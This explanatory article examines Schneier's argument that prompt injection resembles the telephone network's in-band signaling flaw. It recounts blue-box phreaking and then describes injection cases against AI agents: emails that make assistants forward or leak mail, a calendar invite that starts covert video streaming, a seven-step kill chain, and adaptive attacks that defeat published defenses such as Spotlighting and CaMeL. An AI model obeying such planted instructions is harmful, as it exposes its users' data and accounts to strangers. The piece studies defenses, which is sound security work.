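# Bruce Schneier's in-band signaling argument about prompt injection

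## How telephone commands shared a channel with voices

In-band signaling means sending a system's commands over the same channel as the content it carries. The long-distance telephone network of the United States worked this way from the 1950s into the 1970s. Switching machines set up and ended calls with audible tones sent over the same circuits as the callers' voices, so a caller who could produce the right tones could operate the machines. Many callers did this, often to avoid paying. In May 2024, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued that large language models (LLMs), the programs behind today's chatbots, have the same flaw and are therefore open to prompt injection, in which an attacker's text makes an LLM act against the instructions of its developer or user. Short retellings of the telephone story get several things wrong, and some of these errors affect the comparison.

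### How a long-distance call went through

Calls between cities ran over trunks, lines that each carried one conversation at a time between two switches. The switch at one end had to signal to the other when a call was starting, what number it was for and when it was over. Local exchanges did this by interrupting a direct current, but many long-distance trunks were too long for that method or had no continuous conductor to carry the current. *In-Band Single-Frequency Signaling* (Weaver and Newell, 1954) described what the Bell System, the telephone monopoly run by AT&T, used instead.

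While a trunk was idle, equipment at each end sent a steady tone along it, at 2,600 hertz (cycles per second) on newer units. The tone held relays in position at the far end. To begin a call, the near switch stopped the tone, which released the relays, and the far switch prepared to receive a number. When the caller hung up, the tone resumed and the trunk was free again.

The number itself could travel as short bursts of the same tone, copying the pulses of a rotary dial. A faster method, multifrequency signaling, gave each digit a pair of tones drawn from a set of six. *Secrets of the Little Blue Box* (Rosenbaum, 1971), the Esquire article that made the subject famous, gives 700 and 900 Hz as the pair for 1, and 900 and 1,300 Hz as the pair for 5. Two other signals, KP and ST, marked the start and end of the number. All these tones lay within the band that a telephone line carries for speech.

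Signaling in the voice band was attractive because a tone would work on any line, of any type or length, that was good enough for talking. It took no extra bandwidth and needed no new equipment along the route. The Bell engineers Weaver and Newell also mention carrier systems that signaled at 3,700 Hz, just outside the voice path, and others that used a separate telegraph channel. They grant that each approach had advantages, but the one they explain for out-of-band signaling concerns the handling of busy signals, not security.

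The engineers worried that speech would trigger the signaling equipment by accident. Speech contains energy at many frequencies, and a vowel held too long could cut off a call. Their main protection was a "guard" circuit, which measured the sound in the rest of the voice band and used it to oppose the signal. The receiver responded only when the signaling tone was clearly stronger than the other sound and lasted long enough, which was about 50 milliseconds during a conversation on the 2,600 Hz units. Tests on thousands of calls also showed that false signals fell off quickly as the signaling frequency rose, so the engineers picked the highest frequency the lines could reliably handle. The 2,600 Hz unit was also half the size of the older 1,600 Hz one and cost less than half as much.

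Some false signals still got through. In one series of observations on trunks out of New York, engineers counted 69, of which speech caused 48. At 2,600 Hz, the usual cause was the long "e" of "feet". Two of the 69 came from an adult whistling. A whistle is close to a pure tone, so it has very little energy in the rest of the band for the guard circuit to detect. The circuit was designed to prevent accidental signals, and it became less effective the more closely a caller imitated the real one, which made it close to useless against deliberate imitation.

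### One free call, step by step

In November 1960 the *Bell System Technical Journal* printed a 64-page account of the whole signaling scheme, frequencies included. Ralph Barclay, an 18-year-old student at Washington State University, came across it in the library within a week. An excerpt from Phil Lapsley's history *Exploding the Phone*, printed in IEEE Spectrum (2013), tells how Barclay saw in it a way to make free calls. Its example has a caller in Seattle who wants to reach a friend in Denver:

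1. The caller dials directory assistance in New York, which was free at the time. The Seattle switch finds an idle trunk to New York, takes the 2,600 Hz tone off it and sends the number. Seattle's billing equipment records a call to New York directory assistance.
2. Before anyone answers, the caller plays 2,600 Hz into the mouthpiece. The tone runs down the trunk, and the New York switch reacts as it would if Seattle had ended the call: it drops the connection to directory assistance and treats the trunk as idle. Seattle keeps the trunk open, because the switch there goes by the current on the caller's own line, and the caller has not hung up.
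3. The caller stops the tone. For the New York switch, the end of the tone is the start of a new call, and it connects equipment to receive a number.
4. The caller plays KP, the Denver number in tone pairs, and ST. New York puts the call through to Denver.
5. The friend answers. Seattle's billing record still shows only the call to directory assistance.

Rosenbaum watched a demonstration that began with a call to a toll-free 800 number. According to The Stacks Reader's *The Blue Box Is Introduced*, the ringing stopped after the beep, there was "a slight hiccough" on the line, and then only soft white noise, which meant the trunk was open and ready for a number.

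The device in that demonstration was a blue box, a tone generator with about a dozen buttons. It was convenient but hardly necessary. One blue-box maker, whom Rosenbaum calls Al Gilbertson, said that a tone within 30 Hz of the right frequency was enough and that a cheap cassette recorder could supply it. Joe Engressia, a blind student with perfect pitch, whistled instead. A whistler makes one note at a time and so cannot produce tone pairs, but he could still use the older method of dialing by bursts of a single tone. People who explored the network this way called themselves phone phreaks. By the early 1970s, newspapers had published the diagnosis that Schneier would later apply to LLMs. Orth wrote in *For Whom Ma Bell Tolls Not* that the control signals "come over the same circuit we speak on" and called this the company's fatal flaw.

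A toy whistle packed in boxes of Cap'n Crunch cereal happened to sound at 2,600 Hz. The evidence suggests that John Draper, who took the name Captain Crunch from the whistle and made it famous, did not discover its use, though popular accounts usually credit him. Rosenbaum credits an unnamed phreak and reports Draper saying that he learned of the network's weakness from "a couple of blind kids" who wanted him to build a device. Bruggeman (2026), in *Phreaking Politics in Modern America*, names Sid Bernay as one of the discoverers.

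### What AT&T tried first

Bell could hardly keep its tones secret after advertising them for years. Bruggeman describes a magazine advertisement that compared long-distance dialing to playing a tune on a "musical keyboard", and a publicity film with the tone sequences on its soundtrack. Gilbertson, a phreak, told Rosenbaum that Bell later had the incriminating journal issue pulled from engineering libraries. This is only his account, and the tones were already too widely known for the removal to hide them.

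Changing the tones would have meant changing equipment across the country. Gilbertson estimated that new long-distance technology would take "a few billion dollars and twenty years". This was a guess, and he had blue boxes to sell, but the order of magnitude is believable. Gum and Oxford review the company's measures against fraud in *Fun with Dick and Jane*, an article for a Bell System magazine from about 1978, and mention no change of tones. Push-button telephones did use a different set of frequencies from the trunks. A keypad's tones share the line with the customer's voice, so its designers needed frequencies that speech would seldom imitate, and nobody had designed the trunk pairs for that. Phreaks believed that AT&T had chosen different frequencies to keep the trunk tones out of customers' hands. As another partial measure, phone companies began fitting filters to customers' lines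 to block tones such as 2,600 Hz, according to digitalforensics.ch.

Bell put most of its effort into catching fraudsters. It found its first blue box in 1961, and Gum and Oxford report that Bell Laboratories then built units that scanned trunks automatically for signs of fraud. They stress that privacy was a prime consideration, but *News, Updates, and Events*, a page on the website for Lapsley's book *Exploding the Phone*, describes a project named Greenstar that tapped some 33 million calls.

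Billing records also helped expose blue-box calls, which could appear as suspiciously long calls to ordinary numbers. Full Disclosure's *Death of the Blue Box* (1991) reprints testimony from the 1970s in which witnesses told the National Wiretap Commission that nobody has reason to talk to an airline's information desk for half an hour. Between April and October 1973, the telephone company in Las Vegas gave the FBI about 32 suspicious numbers. Five cases led to indictments, and prosecutors declined seven others. An AT&T lawyer told the same commission that the company had been involved in about a thousand cases over the previous decade.

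*Phone Phreak Convention* (Rosenbaum, 1973) reported that the FBI arrested Draper on May 8, 1972. In 1976 the police arrested 160 people for using such boxes, and courts convicted 144 of them. But press reports of the mid-1970s estimated that tens of thousands of people had dabbled in phreaking. Gum and Oxford put provable losses from electronic devices at about $1 million a year, out of some $27 million for toll fraud of all kinds, but they concede that the true electronic total may have been many times greater.

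AT&T may not have exhausted its options. The same magazine printed an interview with an unnamed phreak who claimed that the company already owned equipment able to disable 95 to 98 percent of blue boxes, and was wasting its money on security staff. He had no way to measure that percentage, and he had a grievance. But if he was even roughly right, AT&T could have made the attack rare by patching, without changing the design.

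### Moving the commands to another network

The redesign moved commands off the voice channel. In common-channel signaling, the computers that control two switches exchange messages over a separate data link, which serves many trunks, and the voice circuit carries only voices. This is an example of out-of-band signaling, in which commands travel over a channel that users of the content channel cannot reach. A caller can still whistle 2,600 Hz into the telephone, but the tone no longer works as a command.

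Ritchie and Menard (1978), in *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling*, date the first link of the new Bell system to May 1976, between Madison, Wisconsin, and Chicago. The long-distance network got the system first, with local exchanges to follow. By the 1980s, an international standard, Signaling System 7 (SS7), had taken over. Blue boxes lost most of their use, but they kept working for some years on international routes that still used the old tones.

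Fraud was at most one of several reasons AT&T moved its signaling to a separate channel, and the cure for phreaking came largely as part of an upgrade the company wanted anyway. In *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling: History and Description of a New Signaling System*, Dahlbom and Ryan (1978) judged that the older methods had generally performed adequately. They attributed the switch to the limits of those methods and the need for faster signaling and far more capacity. They added that the concept was not new, but that only recent technology had made it practical on a large scale.

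In-band signaling survived on customers' lines, where the tones of a push-button telephone still reached the local exchange over the same wires as the customer's voice. These keypad tones did little harm because they placed calls from the customer's own line, which the customer was entitled to make and the exchange would bill, whereas the trunk tones gave a caller the powers of an operator. Histories often confuse the two sets of tones, and even Bruggeman describes blue boxes as imitating the "touch-tone system".

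SS7 stopped the blue-box attack but had a different weakness. Its designers assumed that only telephone companies would ever be connected to the signaling network, so switches acted on messages without checking who had sent them. That assumption failed as more companies connected, and in 2014 security researchers showed that anyone who gained access could locate mobile phones and intercept calls and text messages. Separating the channels had kept callers out of the signaling network but did not protect it from intruders who got in another way.

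### Commands and content in a language model

An LLM reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces the tokens likely to follow. In a typical product, the developer writes standing instructions, the user types a request, and the software may add outside documents such as web pages or emails. The model receives all of this text as one sequence and computes its answer from the whole sequence, with no separate input reserved for commands.

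The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something meant to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in material that the LLM will read. For example, someone might ask an agent, meaning an LLM connected to tools such as email or a browser, to summarize the morning's messages. One message, from a stranger, asks the reader to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. If the LLM complies, the stranger has used the person's mailbox without logging in to it.

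## Schneier's argument that prompt injection cannot be patched

A developer could filter out the stranger's email about invoices, or tell the LLM to ignore requests like it. Schneier's complaint is that neither measure does much about the next email, which will use different words. He made the case in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, an essay of about a thousand words for the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, and posted it on his blog on May 13, 2024. It reads as a warning more than a proof, but the argument is easy to lay out:

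1. A computer is open to attack whenever an attacker can make it mistake data for commands.
2. An LLM takes in its data and its commands mixed together.
3. The mixing is part of what makes an LLM useful, because people want what it reads to change what it does.
4. Attackers can vary an injection endlessly, so blocking the known attacks leaves the rest.

Schneier concludes that prompt injection is a structural flaw, one that follows from the design of LLMs and remains after any single attack is blocked. He expects defenses to be piecemeal, and he thinks this limits how far anyone can trust an LLM.

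He supports the first premise with two much older attacks. In a buffer overflow, a program copies input into a fixed stretch of memory without checking its length, so a long input spills into the memory next to it. If the spill overwrites the address the program was about to return to, the processor can run the attacker's input as code. In SQL injection, a program builds a database query by pasting a user's text into a command written in SQL. A quotation mark in that text can close the text field early, and the database then runs whatever follows as part of the command.

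Both attacks have good remedies, which Austria's computer emergency team, CERT.at, reviews in *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025). Memory-safe programming languages handle length checks for the programmer. Prepared statements keep the user's text out of the SQL command, so a quotation mark in that text has nothing to close. SQL injections also come in endless variations, yet prepared statements stop them as a class, so the fourth premise is not enough to support the argument alone. Schneier's argument depends on LLMs having no place for a similar remedy. CERT.at reached the same view, noting that the instruction and the content may both be plain English, that no formal grammar separates them, and that the team had seen nothing equivalent to a prepared statement.

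The telephone comparison also fits prompt injection better in one respect, because the old software attacks exploit programmers' mistakes. A correctly written program has no buffer overflow, for example. An LLM that obeys an instruction in an email is doing roughly what its developers trained it to do, just as the New York switch was working normally when it accepted a caller's 2,600 Hz tone.

### The telephone comparison, part by part

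| Telephone network | Language model |
|---|---|
| A voice circuit that carries speech and signaling tones | A token sequence that carries content and instructions |
| A tone forged by a caller | An instruction planted by an attacker |
| Changed tones, secret tones, filters on customers' lines | Input filters, training against known attacks |
| A separate signaling network (SS7) | A redesign that nobody yet has |

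The row on partial defenses has the weakest historical support. Schneier writes that AT&T could sometimes change its tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but the trunk tones apparently never changed. The filters on customers' lines are a better match, though tones are much easier to filter than injected instructions. A circuit can measure a tone's frequency, while an injected instruction can use any wording or appear inside an image.

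Schneier also writes that SS7 moved the commands "between the phone and the switch" to another channel, but this overlooks the keypad tones, which stayed in the voice band. The tones did little harm because they only let callers do what they were already allowed to do. Developers can likewise restrict what an agent may do, without waiting for a new kind of model.

### Where the email example came from

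In the essay, Schneier gives the example of an AI assistant that handles someone's email. It receives a message telling it to forward the three most interesting recent emails to an attacker, then delete them and the message itself, and it complies.

The same message appears word for word in Willison's *Prompt injection* (2023), a blog post from thirteen months earlier. Schneier presents it as something that happened, but in Willison's post it is a hypothetical. The developer Justin Alvey had shown a prototype assistant that could search his email and send replies, and Willison asked what it would do if someone sent it this text. Willison reported no test and claimed only that, by default, nothing would stop such an assistant from obeying.

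Schneier could have used real cases from the same post. Mark Riedl, for example, had added a line of white text on a white background to his academic profile, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot then described him as an expert on time travel. There have since been cases involving email assistants, including one that Willison (2026) reported in January. When a user asked the assistant Superhuman AI to summarize recent mail, an injected email made it send the contents of dozens of other messages, some of them financial, legal or medical, to an attacker's online form. The company treated the problem as urgent and issued a fix. Willison traced the leak to a rule that let the assistant load images from a Google address. Closing a route like that is the kind of piecemeal defense Schneier had in mind. It stops the leak but does not make the LLM any better at telling whose instructions it is reading.

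### "Can't separate" and "self-modify"

Schneier writes that "we can't separate an LLM's data from its commands", but near the end of the essay he predicts that some AI researcher will someday work out how. The two statements are consistent only if the first is about current LLMs, and his later writing supports that reading. In *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem* (2025), Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan say that prompt injection "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs", because an LLM processes a sequence of tokens and has no mechanism for marking which of them carry privileges. In their January 2026 essay, as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), they call for "fundamental advances in AI science".

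A new design that kept commands and data apart would fulfil Schneier's prediction. To refute him, someone would need a reliable fix that works within the present design.

The prediction is hard to reconcile with his third premise, though. If an LLM is useful because its data can act as commands, separating data from commands should destroy that usefulness. The premise seems too broad. An email about invoices should change what a summary contains, but it need not be able to change the task from summarizing to forwarding. The essay leaves open whether an LLM can allow the first kind of influence and block the second.

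The phrase "self-modify based on their input data" is also confusing, because it treats two processes as one. Training changes an LLM's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, while prompting does not. *Agentic AI and Security*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes a chat as a single document that grows as the user adds text and the LLM adds a suitable continuation. An injected instruction works because it is in that document, and it normally stops working once the document is gone. Malicious text in the training data, which Schneier lists as another form of prompt injection, can affect everyone who uses the model, and its effects will outlast any conversation.

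The confusion can mislead people about remedies. In Slashdot's *Bruce Schneier Reminds LLM Engineers About the Risks of Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities*, a forum discussion of the essay, one reader proposed switching off learning once a model is in use. Another replied that deployed models already work that way. They only seem to modify themselves because the software resends the relevant chat history with every request. Freezing the weights therefore does nothing to prevent prompt injection. Schneier's conclusion still holds, since it requires only that text in the prompt can affect the output. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) still describe injected instructions as sitting in "material incorporated into the AI's learning", although the passage is about attacks on models already in use.

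### Thinking about how a system fails

Schneier described this style of reasoning in his 2008 essay *The Security Mindset*. It opens with a children's ant farm that came with a card for ordering the ants. His friend was surprised that ants could come by mail, but Schneier was more interested in the company's willingness to send live ants to anyone you named. He writes that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how things can be made to fail. He also describes a student who collected her car from a dealership's service department by giving only her last name, and then wondered whether someone else could have done the same.

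Someone with the security mindset would notice that an email assistant will act on email from anybody. Early demonstrations of prompt injection looked harmless. Willison's favorite was a translation program that a user could make talk like a pirate. Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a reply to the 2008 essay, discusses the same reaction to the essay's ants, which is to ask what harm they could do. Once developers connected LLMs to tools, the flaw that had produced pirate talk could expose a mailbox.

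Security people also judge a defense against the whole class of attacks, and assume that the attacker can choose among them. In *Prompt injection explained, with video, slides, and a transcript*, Willison (2023) applies this standard and counts a filter that stops 99% of attacks as a failure. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 tries, and a 95% chance in 300. Real attackers should do better, since they can learn from their failures.

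Attacks are much less likely to succeed against newer models. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and make it leak a secret. Willison (2026) reported in June that some 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts and all had failed. This suggests a success rate below about 1 in 2,000 for attempts of similar quality. It is weak evidence about more skilled attackers, and Willison still advised against using an LLM where an injection could do irreversible damage. In August 2025 Schneier had written, in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". By "secure" he evidently meant that no attack works, which 6,000 failed attempts cannot prove.

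Developers still have to decide what to build while no fix exists. Willison told them that they would sometimes have to refuse. Schneier is milder and asks engineers to balance the power of generative AI against its risks. AT&T's experience partly supports his position. The company ran a telephone network with a known structural flaw for well over a decade, which it could tolerate because the losses it could prove were small. But the losses from an AI agent depend on what the agent can reach.

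### Limiting what an injection can do

Schneier therefore suggests that developers use access controls to limit who may talk to an LLM and what it may do. They can also use a narrower model. He gives the example of a traffic camera that runs on a general-purpose LLM able to read images. Someone might hold up a carefully worded sign and get it to ignore a license plate. This wouldn't work on a vision model that can only read plates, because it doesn't follow instructions. Such a model still makes mistakes, and Schneier and Raghavan note that a sticker can fool computer vision, but the damage is limited to a misread plate.

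In 2026 Schneier and three co-authors extended this advice into a general scheme. In computer security, a kill chain is the series of steps in an attack, which defenders can stop by breaking one of them. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, the research paper behind the essay of the same name, propose seven steps for attacks that begin with an injected prompt:

1. Initial access: the malicious text gets into the LLM's input.
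2. Privilege escalation: it gets the LLM to do things that its training or its developer's instructions forbid.
3. Reconnaissance: it has the LLM find out what tools and data are within reach.
4. Persistence: it lodges in a memory, mailbox or document that the LLM will read again.
5. Command and control: it makes the LLM fetch fresh orders from the internet.
6. Lateral movement: it spreads to other programs or other people.
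7. Action on objective: it steals data, moves money or does whatever else the attacker wanted.

Few attacks need every step. In one demonstration, researchers hid a prompt in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. When the user asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, the prompt caused the assistant to open Zoom and secretly stream video of the user. The attack used neither reconnaissance nor command and control.

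Brodt and colleagues compared 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. Four or more steps were involved in none of the three cases from 2023, seven of the 12 from 2024, and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. They chose prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, so the figures are poor evidence of how common such attacks are. But the figures show how much more an injection can accomplish once an LLM has tools and a memory. Brodt and colleagues therefore consider the comparison with SQL injection an understatement. The root cause is the same, but SQL injection mostly harms a database, while prompt injection can misuse any permission the application has.

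The strategy assumes that the attack's first step will succeed. Schneier and colleagues say that prompt injection cannot be fixed in "current LLM technology", so they want defenders to focus on the later steps. A product might ask the user before saving anything to long-term memory, or give an agent only the tools it needs for the task at hand. The research paper rates 21 kinds of defense, and most of them only make an attack less likely or reduce the harm. It classes just two as outright prevention. One is to run the agent's actions in an isolated environment. The other is to separate instructions from data, which its authors consider possible, though it would take a lot of engineering and make the system much less usable. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that prompt injection simply can't be fixed, but it fits the narrower claim that nobody can separate instructions from data and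 keep today's general-purpose LLM.

The scheme helps least with the email assistant. Forwarding and deleting messages are part of its job, so an attacker doesn't need to defeat its safety training, explore its surroundings or wait for a second session. Brodt and colleagues concede that initial access may be enough when the attacker requests something the model would ordinarily do. Defenders can then block only the action itself, for instance by requiring the user's approval before anything leaves the mailbox, but having to approve every message makes the assistant less useful.

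### How readers received the essay

Willison (2024) quoted the "can't separate" passage on his blog two days after Schneier posted it. The idea was partly Willison's own, and Schneier and Raghavan later credited him with recognizing in 2022 that prompt injection was a problem of architecture as well as filtering.

Readers on Slashdot were divided. One asked who had ever thought a single stream for commands and data was a good idea, and another insisted that a second channel must be possible because LLMs are "just software, not magic". Others replied that picking commands out of ordinary language is a large part of what an LLM is for, and that people fall for phishing in much the same way. One commenter thought the telephone analogy was imperfect but the best so far.

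Microsoft drew the same comparison for LLMs in March 2024, before Schneier did. Others have since used it without attributing it to him. CERT.at opened its survey of confusions between data and code with the 2,600 Hz tone in December 2025. In July 2026 a reader brought up blue boxes in Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack*, a thread about new research on how LLMs keep track of who is speaking. The comparison evidently comes easily to people who know the telephone story, but its popularity is not evidence that the flaw is permanent.

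The best objection came from Medo, a commenter on Schneier's blog, who pointed out that ordinary software assembles an LLM's input from separate sources, such as the developer, the user and an incoming email. That software could tag each part with its source without understanding the text. A model might then learn never to obey text with an untrusted tag. Another reader replied that this only moved the problem elsewhere. Medo granted that it would be difficult to make a model do this reliably and to prove that it did, but saw no reason in principle why it could not be done.

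## Attempts to separate commands from data in language models

Medo's proposal to label text by its source is stronger than it looked in the short exchange under Schneier's essay, because an attacker can't change the label by writing something in an email. Medo also suggested ranking the sources, so that an email assistant would always follow the rules of the company that runs it, follow the user's rules unless they conflicted with the company's, and never follow instructions in an email. Getting an LLM to act on the labels reliably is the hard part.

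Medo thought recent OpenAI work on training models to prioritize instructions from privileged sources was promising but incomplete. Modern LLMs rely on this idea. The software around them wraps each piece of text in role tags, which mark whether it comes from the system, the user or a tool such as a browser, and developers train the LLM to follow the higher-ranking source when instructions conflict.

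### Marking outside text

Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) tried to make the labels harder to overlook. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, they altered untrusted documents throughout, so that every part of the text showed where it came from. In one version, datamarking, software replaced each space with a character such as a caret, and the developer instructed the LLM never to obey text marked this way. In another, software converted the document into base64, a standard code that looks like gibberish to people but that capable LLMs can read.

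They tested the defense on 1,000 documents, each with an injected instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. Without protection, more than half of these attacks succeeded on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Putting symbols at the start and end of the document cut the success rate by about half. Datamarking brought it to about 3% for summaries, and encoding brought it below 2%. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo perform worse on its tasks, though GPT-4 still performed well. These were good results for a defense that needs no retraining, but the attacks were all variations on one simple request, and none were designed to get around the marking.

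The paper also contains Microsoft's telephone comparison, in which Hines and colleagues thought LLMs had a worse problem than the old network. Telephone engineers at least gave commands their own frequencies, whereas commands and content in a prompt are all ordinary tokens and share the same "frequency space". Hines and colleagues exaggerate the contrast by describing the control tones as lying where speech would never overlap with them. The trunk tones were inside the speech band, and a long "e" could trigger the signaling.

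Hines and colleagues are closer to the history when they compare Spotlighting itself to the use of separate frequencies, which reduced accidental signals but did little against deliberate ones. LLMs can also mistake data for commands by accident, as when an assistant carries out a request that the writer of an email meant for a human reader. Hines and colleagues wanted a true second channel, with an LLM that would respond only to commands sent through it, but saw no straightforward way to build one with current architectures.

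### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get an LLM to break its developer's rules. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense and used large amounts of computing power, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

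Nasr and colleagues raised the attack success rate against Spotlighting from as low as 1% with stock attacks to above 95%. They describe Spotlighting as using delimiters, the version Hines and colleagues advised against, so the result may be weak evidence about the encoding version. Against MetaSecAlign, an LLM trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants, who together beat every defense they faced.

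Schneier predicted this pattern, in which each defense stops the attacks its designers had in mind. The pattern doesn't explain why an LLM still follows instructions in text that is correctly tagged as data.

### Why role tags fail

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, investigated whether an LLM identifies a text's role by its tag or by how the text sounds. In normal conversations the two can't be separated, because a user's message both carries the user tag and sounds like a user. The researchers therefore took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one, unchanged, in five different role tags in turn. They recorded the LLM's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token, and trained a simple classifier called a probe to predict the tag from them. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the probe could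 learn only how the tag itself affected the activations.

They then applied the probes to messages from 200 real conversations, after moving the users' text inside tool tags. This created the same mismatch an agent faces when a web page contains a command written as if by its user. Across the four models they tested, the text still registered as 76–88% user and never more than 20% tool. Writing that sounds like a user has much the same effect inside the model as a user tag, and when the two conflict, the style of the writing has more influence.

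To test whether this affects attacks, Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 injection attempts against an agent summarizing web pages. Each attempt used the same command, to send out a private file, but presented it differently. The success rate was 2% when the command registered least as user text and 70% when it registered most.

The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger models may keep better track of their tags. The link between confusion and success is also partly correlational, since a presentation that sounds more like a user might be more persuasive for other reasons. But the link held even among presentations that made the same claim about who was speaking, which makes that explanation less likely.

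The software delivers the tag intact and the attacker can't remove it, yet the LLM gives more weight to cues that the attacker controls. This is the best evidence yet for Schneier's premise that an LLM takes in data and commands mixed together, and it locates the mixing more exactly than he did. An LLM can resist an injection because it registers where the text came from, or because the text resembles attacks from its training. Ye and colleagues think current models rely mostly on the resemblance, which may explain why Nasr and colleagues found that models do well on familiar attacks and badly on new ones.

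### A label in the embeddings

An LLM represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers. In an ordinary LLM, the word "forward" has the same embedding in a user's request as in a stranger's email, so the model has to work out from context whether it belongs to a command. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gave every token two embeddings, the usual one for instructions and a rotated one for data. The method rotates an embedding by 90 degrees by turning each pair of numbers (*x*, *y*) into (−*y*, *x*). This preserves the lengths of the embeddings and the angles between them, so the data tokens keep their relations to one another, and it adds no parameters to the model. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary examples of instructions and data, with no attacks among them. However attackers word their text, they can't control whether its tokens are rotated, so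 the method comes close to the second channel that Hines and colleagues had wanted.

To measure separation, the researchers inserted an unrelated instruction into either the instructions or the data. A model scored well if it followed the inserted instruction when it was among the instructions and ignored it when it was in the data. ASIDE raised scores by between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points over the same models with conventional markers, with little loss of usefulness. It also reduced the average success rate of attacks from 14.7% to 4.9% on the BIPIA-text benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on StruQ-OOD.

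Much of this improvement seems to come from the rotation. When Zverev and colleagues gave injected text the embeddings of instructions, leaving everything else the same, the model carried out almost twice as many injections. But attacks often succeeded even though the model's internal representations clearly separated instructions from data. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe could tell the two apart perfectly from the first layer on, yet attacks on StruQ-OOD still succeeded 47.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the conventional version. The experiments covered small models and single exchanges, and no attacker adapted to the defense, so the figures may overstate ASIDE's effectiveness. They still show that a label can reach an LLM by a route closed to attackers, but how to train the LLM to act on that label remains unsolved.

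### Fixing the plan before reading the mail

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind left the LLM unchanged and separated commands from data in the software around it. Their system, CaMeL, builds on an idea Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how it works. A privileged LLM reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined LLM reads the outside text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan.

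Take again the user who wants the morning's mail summarized, with the stranger's request for invoices among the messages:

1. The privileged LLM writes a plan: fetch this morning's messages, have them summarized, show the summary to the user.
2. The interpreter fetches the messages and labels them untrusted.
3. The quarantined LLM reads them all, including the stranger's. It may well fall for the injection, but it can only return text.
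4. The interpreter labels this text untrusted as well, because it derives from the messages, and shows it to the user.

The plan contains no forwarding step, and an email cannot add one. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), the guarantee is that an injection can only make an answer wrong, not add a tool call.

A wrong answer can still do harm. The stranger's message might make the summary omit an important email or include a false warning from the user's bank. The danger is greater when a later step of the plan uses the answer. In an example from the CaMeL paper that Willison discusses, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, using the address in the meeting notes. Someone who can tamper with the notes can substitute another address, and the assistant then sends the document there while following its plan exactly.

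Willison's original design had no defense against this. CaMeL adds one by tracking where each piece of data has been, a technique that *CaMeLoT* (2026) traces to computer security research of the 1970s. The address came from untrusted notes, so a rule on the email tool can block the message or ask the user to approve it. However, somebody has to write and maintain these rules, and people who see too many approval requests start agreeing to everything. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say they have not fully solved prompt injection.

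The tracking can also miss ways that untrusted data affects a plan. If a plan cancels a meeting when an email says the deal is off, a stranger who sends that email can decide whether the meeting takes place, even though no untrusted data goes into the cancellation itself. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* concludes that labels that follow only data are not enough for every plan. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks using false data succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with its rules switched on, compared with 49.1% against an undefended agent. CaMeL's failures were partly due to a fixable bug in the published code, which dropped the untrusted label when the quarantined LLM extracted a value.

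### What the fixed plan costs

None of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested resembled CaMeL. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL against adaptive attacks in simulated banking, messaging and travel tasks. The table compares agents with and without CaMeL on five models.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defense | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, CaMeL |
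|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

The few successful attacks on CaMeL, all in the travel tasks, may overstate its weakness. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the benchmark counted a travel "attack" in CaMeL's original evaluation as a success only because the agent had quoted a hotel review word for word.

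The loss of usefulness is severe, though. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, similarly reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The privileged LLM has to write a program for handling emails and files it has never seen, and it can't look at them when something goes wrong. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that this loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The results in the table only partly support this. GPT-5.4-mini lost far fewer tasks than the older GPT-4o-mini, but DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the best performer without a defense, lost the most.

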